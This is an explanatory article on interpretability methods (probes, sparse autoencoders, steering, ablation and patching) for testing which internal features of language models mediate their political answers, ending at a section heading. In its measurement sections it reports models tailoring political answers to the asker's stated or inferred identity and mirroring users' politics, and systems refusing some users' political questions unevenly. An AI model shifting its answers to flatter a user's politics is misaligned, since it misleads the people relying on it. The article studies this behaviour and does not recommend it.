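# Causal evidence for the internal features behind language models' political answers

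## What it means for a feature to mediate a political answer

When a language model receives the question "Should abortion be legal?", it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It transforms those lists through a few dozen layers, then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model uses these probabilities to produce its reply. Interpretability researchers study the numbers computed between the input and the output, and have found that many of them track properties a person can name. On the abortion question, some of these numbers plausibly track pregnancy, health, law and the formal style in which people tend to discuss these topics. Some may also track a pro-life or pro-choice position, or left and right in general.

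Researchers have found candidates for several items on that list. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) lists internal features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with labels such as "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" and "Left-wing political ideologies". *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes two features in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. One responds to social-justice advocacy on abortion and guns, and the other responds to formal, numbered prose on almost any topic. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) places 9,493 common words along a liberal–conservative axis in the same model.

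We cannot tell which of these features produce the answer from their activity alone. A pregnancy feature is active on nearly every abortion question, however the model answers, because the questions are about pregnancy. A pro-life feature might be active because the model is about to take that side or argue against it.

### Directions, dictionaries and edits

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. Most current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running activation per token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token and runs through 32 layers.

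A *direction* is another list of the same length, like a compass bearing in 4,096 dimensions. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding the products gives the projection, a number that measures how far the activation points in that direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, and that they fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions.

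One of two common ways to find such directions is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe at each layer to tell Republican authors from Democratic ones. The weights of the layer 18 probe form a direction, and projecting another text's activations onto it gives that text a partisan score, which is positive if the text leans Republican and negative if it leans Democratic.

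The other is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b

Here h is the activation, i runs over the features in the dictionary, zᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i on this token, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. The term b is a constant list of numbers that the autoencoder always adds. Training favours a close match to h while keeping most of the zᵢ at zero. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues built for Claude 3 Sonnet held up to about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The model still contains whatever the dictionary misses, which could include part of a political signal.

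An SAE needs no party labels, but its features have no names, so a person or another model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a description. Anthropic warns that these descriptions capture the topic of those texts and do not necessarily show which way the feature pushes the model's output. They can also be loose. Tam's abortion-and-guns feature, for example, was also active on prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

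From here on, *feature* means a direction or a learned-dictionary unit that researchers take to represent one property.

To find out what a feature does, researchers edit it while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, h ← h + αd, where α sets the strength. *Ablation* removes the feature's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. For a direction d of length one, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of what determines which language a model writes in, uses the rule

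h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

where μ is the average activation. After the edit the projection onto d is the average one, and everything perpendicular to d stays as it was.

*Patching* replaces an internal value in one run with its value from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two answers.

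### Three roles a feature can have

One set of labels describes what a feature represents. A *subject feature* represents what a text is about, such as pregnancy or law, whatever side the text takes. A *stance feature* changes value with the position a text takes on an issue when the subject stays fixed. A *register feature* represents style or format. We can't tell from these labels how a feature affects the answer, and even a stance feature may have no effect.

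A feature can relate to a political answer in one of three ways. A *mere correlate* is active alongside the answer, but altering it does not change the answer. An *enabling feature* is one the model needs in order to understand the question, but it favours neither side. A *mediator* of the position carries the difference between one answer and the other. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "mediator" more generally, as in the statistics of causation, for any intermediate variable on the path from an input to an output. In its example, a model's refusal of a request might depend on a concept of toxicity or on something superficial that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. The two look identical from outside, but the first is much more likely to hold up on new inputs.

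Suppose two prompts ask whether abortion should be legal, and differ only in that one opens with "As a progressive Democrat" and the other with "As a conservative Republican". The reply's *answer margin* is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". In this invented example, the margin is +2.0 after the progressive opening and −1.0 after the conservative one. The table shows what a researcher might then see on the progressive prompt.

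| Feature | Role | Margin after deleting the feature | Margin after copying in its value from the conservative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | Mere correlate | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Pregnancy | Enabling feature | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Position on abortion | Mediator | +0.5 | −1.0 |

Deletion makes pregnancy and position look almost the same. Copying separates them: pregnancy has the same value in both runs, so swapping it is no change at all, whereas the position feature brings the other prompt's answer along with it. (In a real model the copied value would more likely move the margin part of the way, because several features would share the work.)

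An enabling feature is also a cause. If an experimenter removes the model's representation of what the question is about, its answer will change, and the experimenter can correctly report that the feature has a causal effect on the political answer, even if the feature has no political content. Deleting an enabling feature also need not move the margin toward zero. A model that has lost track of the subject of an abortion question is in effect answering "Should it be legal?", and if it tends to say yes to that, deleting the pregnancy feature will look like a shift to the pro-choice side.

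Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". While completing it, a model holds several pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the statement concerns a location. Ablating activations does damage if they matter for any of these, whereas patching lets the experimenter choose which one to test. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language, and patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where it represents the landmark. In another of their examples, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two, but not the parts that register that the sentence is about a political leader,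 since that is true of both prompts.

A feature is a mediator only relative to a contrast. For example, if a question about abortion is compared with a question about immigration, a feature representing pregnancy may well mediate the difference between the replies. "This feature mediates the model's answer on abortion" is therefore shorthand, and the full claim has to name the two inputs, or the two answers, whose difference the feature carries.

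The definition of a mere correlate also needs two qualifications. The first is that "altering it changes nothing" has to mean altering the feature within the values it normally takes. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a published feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that tends to be active on names the model does not know. Strong steering with this feature made the model decline 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. Setting the feature, at one token, to a value near the top of its natural range raised that share by only 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. Pushing it past that range at the same token raised the share by 12 points. A large enough push can apparently set off computations that the feature does not drive in ordinary use.

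Disabling a component can also make a real cause look weaker than it is, because backup components can take over, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. If deleting a single feature doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the feature merely correlates with it.

### What counts as a political answer

All of this assumes some number for "the answer", and researchers get that number in different ways.

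The simplest method is *forced choice*, in which the model must pick from a fixed set of options and the experimenter counts the picks. Anthropic did this with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration, drawing ten samples per question. With ten samples, the estimate for any one question can only move in steps of ten percentage points, and Anthropic says log-probabilities would be more precise.

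The answer margin is the difference between two of those log-probabilities. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before converting these scores to probabilities, and a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so for one-token answers the margin is the difference between two logits. Che and Li measure a grammatical choice (singular against plural verb) this way, and the same calculation works for "Yes" against "No". The margin is especially useful for studying features because it can show an edit's effect even when the winning answer stays the same, as when the margin falls from 2.0 to 1.2.

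The margin ignores every reply other than "Yes" and "No", which is a weakness. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the margin is about 1.1. If they have 0.006 and 0.002, the margin is still about 1.1, although the model will nearly always reply with something else. This matters a lot for politics, where models often refuse to answer or survey both sides. Given the open prompt "Abortion access in America should be...", the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B calls the issue "a complex and sensitive topic" and lists arguments for and against. Tam points out that a forced choice removes this option, and suggests that the left lean in many earlier studies may be partly a product of the format.

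The remaining method is *scored open text*, in which the model writes freely and human readers or other models rate what it wrote. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems and had two language models from different developers judge each reply, with human coding as a check. The design separates whether a system takes a position from which position it takes, and it counts a reply with no position as a refusal. On abortion, OpenAI's system answered everyone and mirrored each user's politics, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Anthropic's Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. An answer margin for Gemma on this question could therefore be well defined and still describe a choice that the system never makes in conversation.

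### How far the measured position moves

Even after a researcher chooses one of these measures, the result depends on how the question is presented, and several studies from 2026 measure how much.

The wording of a question can change a model's political answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that ask about the same policy in the vocabulary of opposite camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across ten models, switching terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points on a five-point scale. These terms are not exact synonyms, so some of the change may be a reasonable response to a slightly different question. The effect also appears in open-text answers, so the multiple-choice format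 cannot fully explain it.

The identity of the person asking matters even more. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two openings in the invented example above come from this paper. When the asker stated no identity, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican survey respondents on 70–77% of 500 strongly partisan items. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

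In a follow-up, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which option the person asking wanted to hear. With no stated identity, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel treat such reports as evidence about the models' behaviour, not their internal computation, which seems right. Still, the result complicates the search for a mediator because it suggests that a feature that encodes the difference between the two identity prompts could represent the *user's* politics, or the reply the user expects, without representing the model's own position.

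Language, answer format and the manner of asking also affect a model's political answers. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording and format for each condition. The test has 62 items and yields an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Changing the language often shifted the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and changing the instruction phrasing or the form of the answer keys shifted it too. The order of the options can also distort the score. A model that always picked the first option in the standard order would score +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian range. Scores were 1.91 points further left on the economic axis when models reasoned in text before choosing than when the choice was read off directly, but the size of this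 difference is uncertain because the comparison used only 12 matched prompt settings per model. In earlier work that Timoneda cites, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave significantly different answers about abortion when asked in Polish or Swedish.

The measured positions still contain some signal. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) rephrased its voting prompts and found that smaller models sometimes changed their votes while larger ones stayed highly stable. The broad ideological pattern held under every rephrasing. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language shifts the scores but usually doesn't change their order. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 70% of individual answers pointed toward the left-libertarian corner, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, was at exactly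 50%. Its overall score is close to the centre, but this is not evidence of moderate views, because its answers show no consistent direction that a feature could explain.

A model's political answers can change with the wording, language and format of the prompt, so a finding about an internal feature is established only for the conditions the researcher tested. These changes also give researchers pairs of prompts that have the same subject but produce different answers, which is the kind of contrast that a claim about a mediator requires.

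In this literature, *opinion* is best read as a pattern of answers across such conditions, which does not imply a belief. Debevc and colleagues write that a score away from the centre is "not guaranteed to be a political belief", only a statistical tendency tied to the content of the questions. A feature can mediate the difference between two such patterns whether or not the model believes anything about abortion.

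## What probes and activation patterns show, and why they do not show causation

The easiest way to look for political features is to record a model's activations without intervening on them. A researcher runs the model on many texts whose party or ideology is known, stores the activations, and looks for values that vary with the text's politics. Such studies have found strong political signals in small open models, but any of these signals could correlate with the model's answer without causing it.

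### Probes trained on roll-call votes

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed the attention heads of Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, three open chat models with about seven billion parameters each. Attention heads are the components of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. Each model has 32 layers with 32 heads per layer, and each head computes its own short list of numbers before adding its result to the residual stream.

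They measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists compute from roll-call votes. The method places every legislator in a low-dimensional space so that the positions reproduce the recorded votes as well as possible, and members who usually vote together end up close to each other. The first dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

Kim and colleagues wrote 552 prompts, one for each member of the 116th Congress (2019–2021) and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". For each of a model's 1,024 attention heads, they fitted a linear probe to the head's output on half of the politicians and used it to predict the scores of the other half. The best head in each model reached a rank correlation with the actual scores of 0.854 (Llama), 0.846 (Mistral) and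 0.861 (Vicuna), where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 an unrelated one. Non-linear probes did about as well, which supports the idea that the information lies along a direction. When they shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so trying 1,024 heads does not explain the high correlations.

Party membership could account for most of the probes' headline score, although the probes probably do pick up something finer than party. Suppose two parties of equal size do not overlap on the ideology scale, which is close to the truth for a recent Congress. A predictor that identifies every member's party correctly but orders the members within each party at random will have a rank correlation of 0.75. If its ordering within each party instead correlates with the true one at r, the total is 0.75 + 0.25r, so a score of 0.85 requires an r of only 0.4.

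The transfer test is more impressive. Kim and colleagues applied the probes from the 32 most predictive heads in each model, without retraining, to prompts that began a statement from one of 400 American news outlets. The averaged predictions correlated with the outlets' slant, as rated by politically balanced panels at Ad Fontes Media, at 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. A probe that had only memorised politicians' voting scores could not do this. For 411 political parties outside the United States, the correlation in Llama fell to 0.531. It was above 0.84 for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and negative for some other countries.

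Kim and colleagues also read one Mistral attention head at each token while the model wrote essays covering both sides of an issue. In the abortion essay, the reading was liberal over the words "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" and conservative over the passage presenting abortion as the ending of a human life. The head seems to track the viewpoint expressed at each point in the text, which makes it a plausible stance feature. But the stance belongs to whoever the sentence is describing, so the reading changes within a single reply and doesn't show which side the model would take if it had to pick one.

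### How much of the signal comes with the name

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), a Brown University thesis, repeated the congressional experiment and extended it to the European Parliament. Its models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The extension covered 695 members of the 1999–2004 parliament, whose left–right scores other researchers had computed from roll-call votes by the same method used for Congress. In a control, the prompt named an American politician but only asked the model to reverse the letters of the name.

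| Best head's rank correlation with ideology | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress, asked for a statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, asked for a statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| 116th Congress, asked to reverse the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The European signal is real but much weaker. The age of the data does not explain the drop, because American legislators from the same years scored between 0.798 and 0.874. Nourji suggests that English-language training text mentions European members less often, and that the European left–right dimension may not match the American one.

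The bottom row, where the task is to reverse the letters of a politician's name, matters more for causation. This task has no political content, and the correct output doesn't depend on the politician's party. Yet a probe can still predict ideology from the activations at around 0.7, roughly what party alone would give. The model apparently retrieves a politician's affiliation when it processes the name, whether or not the task requires it. The ideology signal very likely doesn't affect the reply to this prompt, but a probe can't distinguish this case from one where the signal does.

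Nourji found that largely the same heads best predicted ideology in Congress and in the European Parliament (the two rankings of heads correlated at 0.85 to 0.92). Rankings from the name-reversal task correlated with the political ones at only 0.48 to 0.62, so political prompts seem to add something beyond name recognition. Nourji calls the method diagnostic rather than causal, and Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, says it remains unclear how such representations contribute to models' decisions.

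### A partisan direction from congressional tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam avoided the problem of names by training probes on text. The dataset contains 190,491 tweets from September 2016 to February 2023, and the probes use the residual stream of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each tweet.

Tam reports the results as AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the first five layers, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It climbed through the next nine, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and then rose slowly to 0.945 at the end of the network. At layer 18, where Tam chose to work, the AUC was 0.935 in cross-validation, which scores each tweet with a probe trained on other tweets.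 Projecting the tweets onto the final direction gave an AUC of 0.945. The average Republican and Democratic scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

When Tam asked the model for the party of each tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the AUC because they are on different scales. If both groups of scores followed bell curves 1.94 standard deviations apart, a cutoff midway between them would label about 83% of tweets correctly, which is a fairer figure to compare with 64%. The activations still contain much information about party that the model fails to turn into a correct answer when asked. Tam suggests that the model uses the rest implicitly, in framing and tone, but the probe gives no evidence either way.

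A party label also correlates with things other than ideology, such as whether the party is in government. In *Text to ideology or text to party status?*, Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2014) trained a word-counting classifier on speeches given in the Canadian Parliament while the Liberals governed. It told Liberals from conservatives with up to 96.9% accuracy, but it had mostly learned the language of government and opposition. The words that best distinguished Liberals included "hon" and "member", which ministers use to address a questioner politely, and those for conservatives included "why" and "prime", as in "Prime Minister". When the researchers tested across two parliaments between which the parties had swapped roles, the classifier's performance dropped sharply.

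Tam's tweets span both the Trump and Biden presidencies, so each party was in opposition for part of the period, which helps separate ideology from opposition status. Still, one of Tam's strongest Republican features responds to attacks on the Biden administration, and opposition status could explain that as well as conservatism could. Hirst and colleagues point out another problem in earlier work on the US Senate, where 44 of the 50 senators in the test data had also appeared in the training data. A classifier can then score well by recognising individual speakers. The same could happen with tweets from a few hundred politicians unless each author's tweets are all in the training set or all in the test set.

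### Why two partisan directions can differ so much

A simpler way to get a partisan direction is to average the activations for Republican tweets and Democratic tweets separately, then subtract one average from the other. At layer 18 this direction had an AUC of only 0.715. Both directions come from the same tweets and labels, so the size of the gap needs explaining.

An example adapted from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, shows how it can arise. Imagine an activation with just two numbers:

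x₁ = y + n  and  x₂ = n

Here y is +1 for a Republican tweet and −1 for a Democratic one, and n is the tweet's formality, which is unrelated to party in this example and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The average Republican tweet is then (1, 0) and the average Democratic tweet is (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along x₁ only. Because x₁ varies much more with formality than with party, this direction has an AUC of about 0.71. A classifier can learn to compute x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly and gives an AUC of 1.

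In general, if the activations vary in the same way within both parties, the best linear direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_D)

where μ_R and μ_D are the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within a party. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction away from noisy combinations of numbers. The two methods agree only when there is no such structure to exploit, and a language model's residual stream has plenty of it.

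Haufe and colleagues call x₂ a *suppressor variable*. It has no association with the label, but the classifier gives it as much weight as x₁ because it cancels noise. So a large weight in a probe does not prove that the number it multiplies is related to politics. The direction (1, −1) is also odd to add to an activation, because it lowers the formality reading while raising the party reading.

The gap between 0.715 and 0.945 could mean that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, as Tam suggests. But the gap does not establish this, because the toy example produces the same kind of gap with a single party signal.

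### Taking a partisan score apart

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used the layer 18 direction to score the model's activations on 84 prompts about contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The aligned chat model's mean score was 0.169, and almost every prompt scored positive, which is the Republican side. Tweets by Republican members of Congress averaged 0.080 and those by Democrats −0.086. Taken at face value, these scores would make the model about twice as Republican as the average Republican in Congress, yet its replies to the same prompts were even-handed summaries.

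To find the source of the score, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer 18 activations of the tweets, with 32,768 features of which at most 64 could be active at once. Because the autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum, the partisan score splits into a sum too:

h·ω = b·ω + Σᵢ zᵢ(dᵢ·ω) + ε·ω

Here ω is the probe direction and ε is whatever part of the activation the dictionary misses. The other symbols are those of the earlier formula, with b as the constant. Averaged over the 84 prompts, the pieces are:

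| Part of the score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |
| Total (rounded) | 0.169 | 100% |

Two thirds of the apparent Republican lean is a constant, 0.114, that the autoencoder adds to every activation regardless of the prompt, so it can't explain why the model gives one answer rather than another. Tam interprets the constant as the average congressional tweet's position on the axis. That is hard to reconcile with the tweet scores, which put the average between −0.086 and 0.080. A learned constant need not equal the average of the data, because the features' own average contributions are added to it, so it may be safest not to read a political meaning into the 0.114.

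Kim and colleagues' probes have a similar problem with the zero point. Across 90 essays per model, the average reading was slightly right of zero for all three models (0.143 for Mistral and about 0.05 for the others), yet GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a rater, placed all three models' unedited statements on the liberal side. The essays and statements came from different prompts, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that zero on a probe's scale need not be the political centre.

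The remaining 0.041 is the net total from features that push in opposite directions. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push toward the Republican side by a combined 0.232, and about 30 push toward the Democratic side by 0.191. Tam attributes 79.4% of the difference to feature 32143, the formal-prose feature mentioned earlier. Its average activation is 1.2 and its direction has a projection of 0.027 onto the partisan axis, so it contributes about 0.03 (1.2 × 0.027).

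The 79.4% is a share of what remains after the two sides nearly cancel, so it makes the feature's contribution look larger than it is. The same 0.03 is about 14% of the total Republican push and about a fifth of the full score. If the two sides had cancelled a little more closely, the feature's share would have exceeded 100%.

Feature 32143 is nevertheless the largest single contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts, all except steak, so it matters whether that description is right. Tam read the tweets on which it is most active, eighteen by Republicans and two by Democrats. They cover subjects including the January 6 attack, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, Chinese military spending and fentanyl, but share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points, cited statistics and the tone of a formal inquiry. This looks like a register feature. The chat model has learned to write formal, structured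 answers, and most of the people who wrote that way in this collection of tweets were Republicans, so the model's style shows up as a partisan lean. Tam's label rests on correlational evidence too, since it comes from reading the top tweets, but it fits the model's behaviour much better than a hidden Republican opinion does.

Tam's abortion-and-guns feature, number 12677, presents the opposite problem, because it looks thoroughly political. Of its 30 most activating tweets, 28 fit that label and had a Democratic slant. In the base model (the version before alignment training), it was active on six of the 84 prompts. Three of these mentioned abortion, Planned Parenthood or the American Civil Liberties Union. It was less active on the other three, which were the breakfast and car-buying prompts mentioned earlier and one about retirement savings. The top 30 tweets don't reveal this weaker activity,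 because they show only the feature's highest values. The dictionary's design may partly explain it, because the features were learned from politicians' tweets but have to represent every prompt, including one about breakfast. In the aligned model, feature 12677 was at zero on all 84 prompts, so at layer 18 it contributed nothing to that model's careful reply on abortion.

### Four ways to rank features

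With tens of thousands of features to choose from, researchers need a rule for deciding which ones count as political. Four rules are common, and they can produce quite different lists. The simplest two compare the parties directly. One takes the difference in a feature's *mean activation* between Republican and Democratic texts, and the other takes the difference in *firing frequency*, the share of texts on which the feature is active at all. Here are three invented features:

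| Feature | Active on Republican / Democratic tweets | Strength when active | Difference in mean activation | Difference in firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border slogan | 2% / 0% | 5.0 | 0.10 | 2 points |
| Formal prose | 100% / 100% | 1.3 / 1.1 | 0.20 | 0 points |
| Committee work | 40% / 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 20 points |

The formal prose feature has the highest mean activation, and the committee work feature fires most often. The border slogan feature ranks first on neither measure, but it is the only one of the three that identifies a tweet's party whenever it is active.

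The *probe coefficient* is the weight a feature receives when a classifier predicts party from all the features together. Tam ranked features by this coefficient, which is good at finding rare but informative features like the slogan. Of the ten features with the largest coefficients at layer 18, five had top tweets almost entirely from one party. But a coefficient depends on which other features are available and on the scale of the feature's activations, and it can be large for suppressors. Feature 7612 was also in the top ten, though its 30 strongest tweets split 16 to 14 between the parties and shared only a combative tone. Tam attributes its rank to the variance of its activation. It could also be a suppressor that helps the classifier discount hostility, which both parties express.

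*Alignment* is the projection of a feature's direction onto the probe direction, written dᵢ·ω in the formula above. It depends only on these two directions, not on whether the feature is active. Multiplying alignment by the feature's strength gives the feature's contribution to the score, which is how feature 32143 ranked first despite an alignment of only 0.027.

Tam notes that coefficients and alignments need not agree, and in these data they led to very different features. The 20 features with the largest coefficients are the ones that best identify a politician's party from a tweet, but only one of them was active at all when the aligned model was about to answer the 84 prompts, and it was not feature 32143.

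All four rules also assume that a direction means the same thing in every context. *Persona Perspectives* tested this by instructing Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. With no instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on a good–bad axis (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to the liberal end were also closer to "good" (0.75), and under the conservative persona, words closer to the conservative end were (0.79). The researchers also trained probes to recognise true statements with no persona in place. These probes classified most controversial claims popular with liberals as true when the model had no persona, and as false when it had the conservative one. Each probe's direction was fixed, so the activations must have changed. Seven other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters,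 showed similar changes in the relations between axes.

A feature could top all of these rankings and still have no effect on the answer. In Llama-2-7b-chat, a head in layer 26 predicted politicians' scores nearly as well as the best head (0.840 against 0.854). But when Kim and colleagues pushed the predictive heads in layers 22 to 32 to the left or right, the push had almost no correlation with the rated slant of the text (−0.022, compared with 0.540 for heads in earlier layers). The late heads may only record a viewpoint that earlier layers have already passed on.

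## Text designs that separate a position from its subject

All the ranking rules above compare texts from two political camps, so their results depend on which texts the researcher collected. If the camps tend to write about different subjects, a feature that represents a subject will look like one that represents a position.

In an invented example, a pregnancy feature has an activation of 3.0 on every text that mentions pregnancy and 0 on every other text, whichever side the text takes. A researcher collects equal numbers of anti-abortion and pro-choice texts. Pregnancy comes up in 80% of the anti-abortion texts but 30% of the pro-choice ones, which more often discuss courts and privacy.

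| Texts compared | Anti-abortion average | Pro-choice average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Texts that mention pregnancy | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Texts that don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier that used only this feature would label 75% of the texts correctly. Collecting more texts of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1.5 more precise. The difference disappears when the researcher compares only texts that mention pregnancy.

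The pregnancy feature has the same value in pro-choice and anti-abortion texts about pregnancy, so it doesn't represent the position. A model could still use a text's focus on pregnancy as a clue to who is writing, since dwelling on pregnancy may be part of how people argue against abortion.

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) discusses a CNN commentary on a speech by Donald Trump. The commentary names several politicians and uses many adjectives such as "petty" and "vindictive". If a classifier rates the text as negative, correlations can't show whether the rating came from the politicians named, which would be a political bias, or from the adjectives, which would not.

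### Pairs that differ only in position

The most direct remedy is to write texts in pairs, such as "The state should allow abortion" and "The state should not allow abortion". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two texts share, including the subject and most of the vocabulary. Averaging over many pairs removes accidental differences, but it can't remove a difference that recurs in every pair. If every pair follows this example, the anti-abortion text always contains "not", so the resulting direction could represent negation. The researcher can fix this by using "ban" instead of "allow" in half the pairs, which puts the "not" on the pro-choice side and evens out the average length of the two sides.

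Another option is to write pairs of texts that differ in only one word. One text reads "Anna wants abortion to stay legal and Ruth wants it banned. Anna is right." The other ends with "Ruth is right." Swapping the two women's views in half the pairs cancels any effect of the names. People don't normally write like this, so a direction found with these pairs should also be tested on ordinary text.

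Researchers often have a language model write the pairs, but asking a model to even out the tone or length of two texts may also move their positions. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts and told them to preserve the original's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), separately for each topic. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, even among posts that stayed on their original side.

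Style may explain some of that shift. The score depends on how closely a text resembles human posts for and against, and a polished text might resemble one group's posts more for reasons unrelated to opinion. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that adding an ideological viewpoint to the instructions moved the scores in the expected direction, which suggests the scores reflect opinion at least in part.

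### Crossing subject with position

With abortion pairs alone, a researcher can't tell whether a direction represents a position on abortion, a general left–right position or an attitude to bans. To distinguish these, they need a grid in which every subject appears with every position, along with apolitical texts on subjects that abortion texts tend to touch on (pregnancy, health and law). The texts should also vary in style. The table shows part of such a grid, with invented activations for four ideal features.

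| Text | Pregnancy | Against abortion | General right | Formal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual post for legal abortion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual post against abortion | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Formal brief for legal abortion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal brief against abortion | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Casual post for more immigration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual post against immigration | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
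| Formal leaflet on morning sickness | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Casual post about a sprained ankle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal guide to making a will | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The apolitical rows help identify the subject feature. The pregnancy feature is equally active on both sides of the abortion debate and on the leaflet. A feature that was active on both sides but not on the leaflet would represent something narrower, perhaps the abortion dispute itself. A feature that was active on both sides, the leaflet and the sprained ankle text would more likely represent health.

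To find a stance feature, researchers compare text from the two sides while holding subject and style fixed. A difference only on abortion suggests a feature for positions on that issue, while a difference in the same direction on immigration, taxes and guns also suggests a general left–right feature. Guns are especially useful for American politics because the left usually favours restrictions on guns but opposes them on abortion, so a feature that represents bans would lean right on abortion and left on guns.

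A researcher can detect a register feature by comparing formal and casual texts with the same subject and position. This comparison would directly test Tam's reading of the formal-prose feature. A feature may respond to several of these properties, so more than one comparison may show a difference.

The grid works only if every cell contains the same number of texts, or if the researcher averages within cells before comparing them. Otherwise the comparison can have the same imbalance, 80% versus 30%, as the pregnancy example.

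### New issues, sources and speakers

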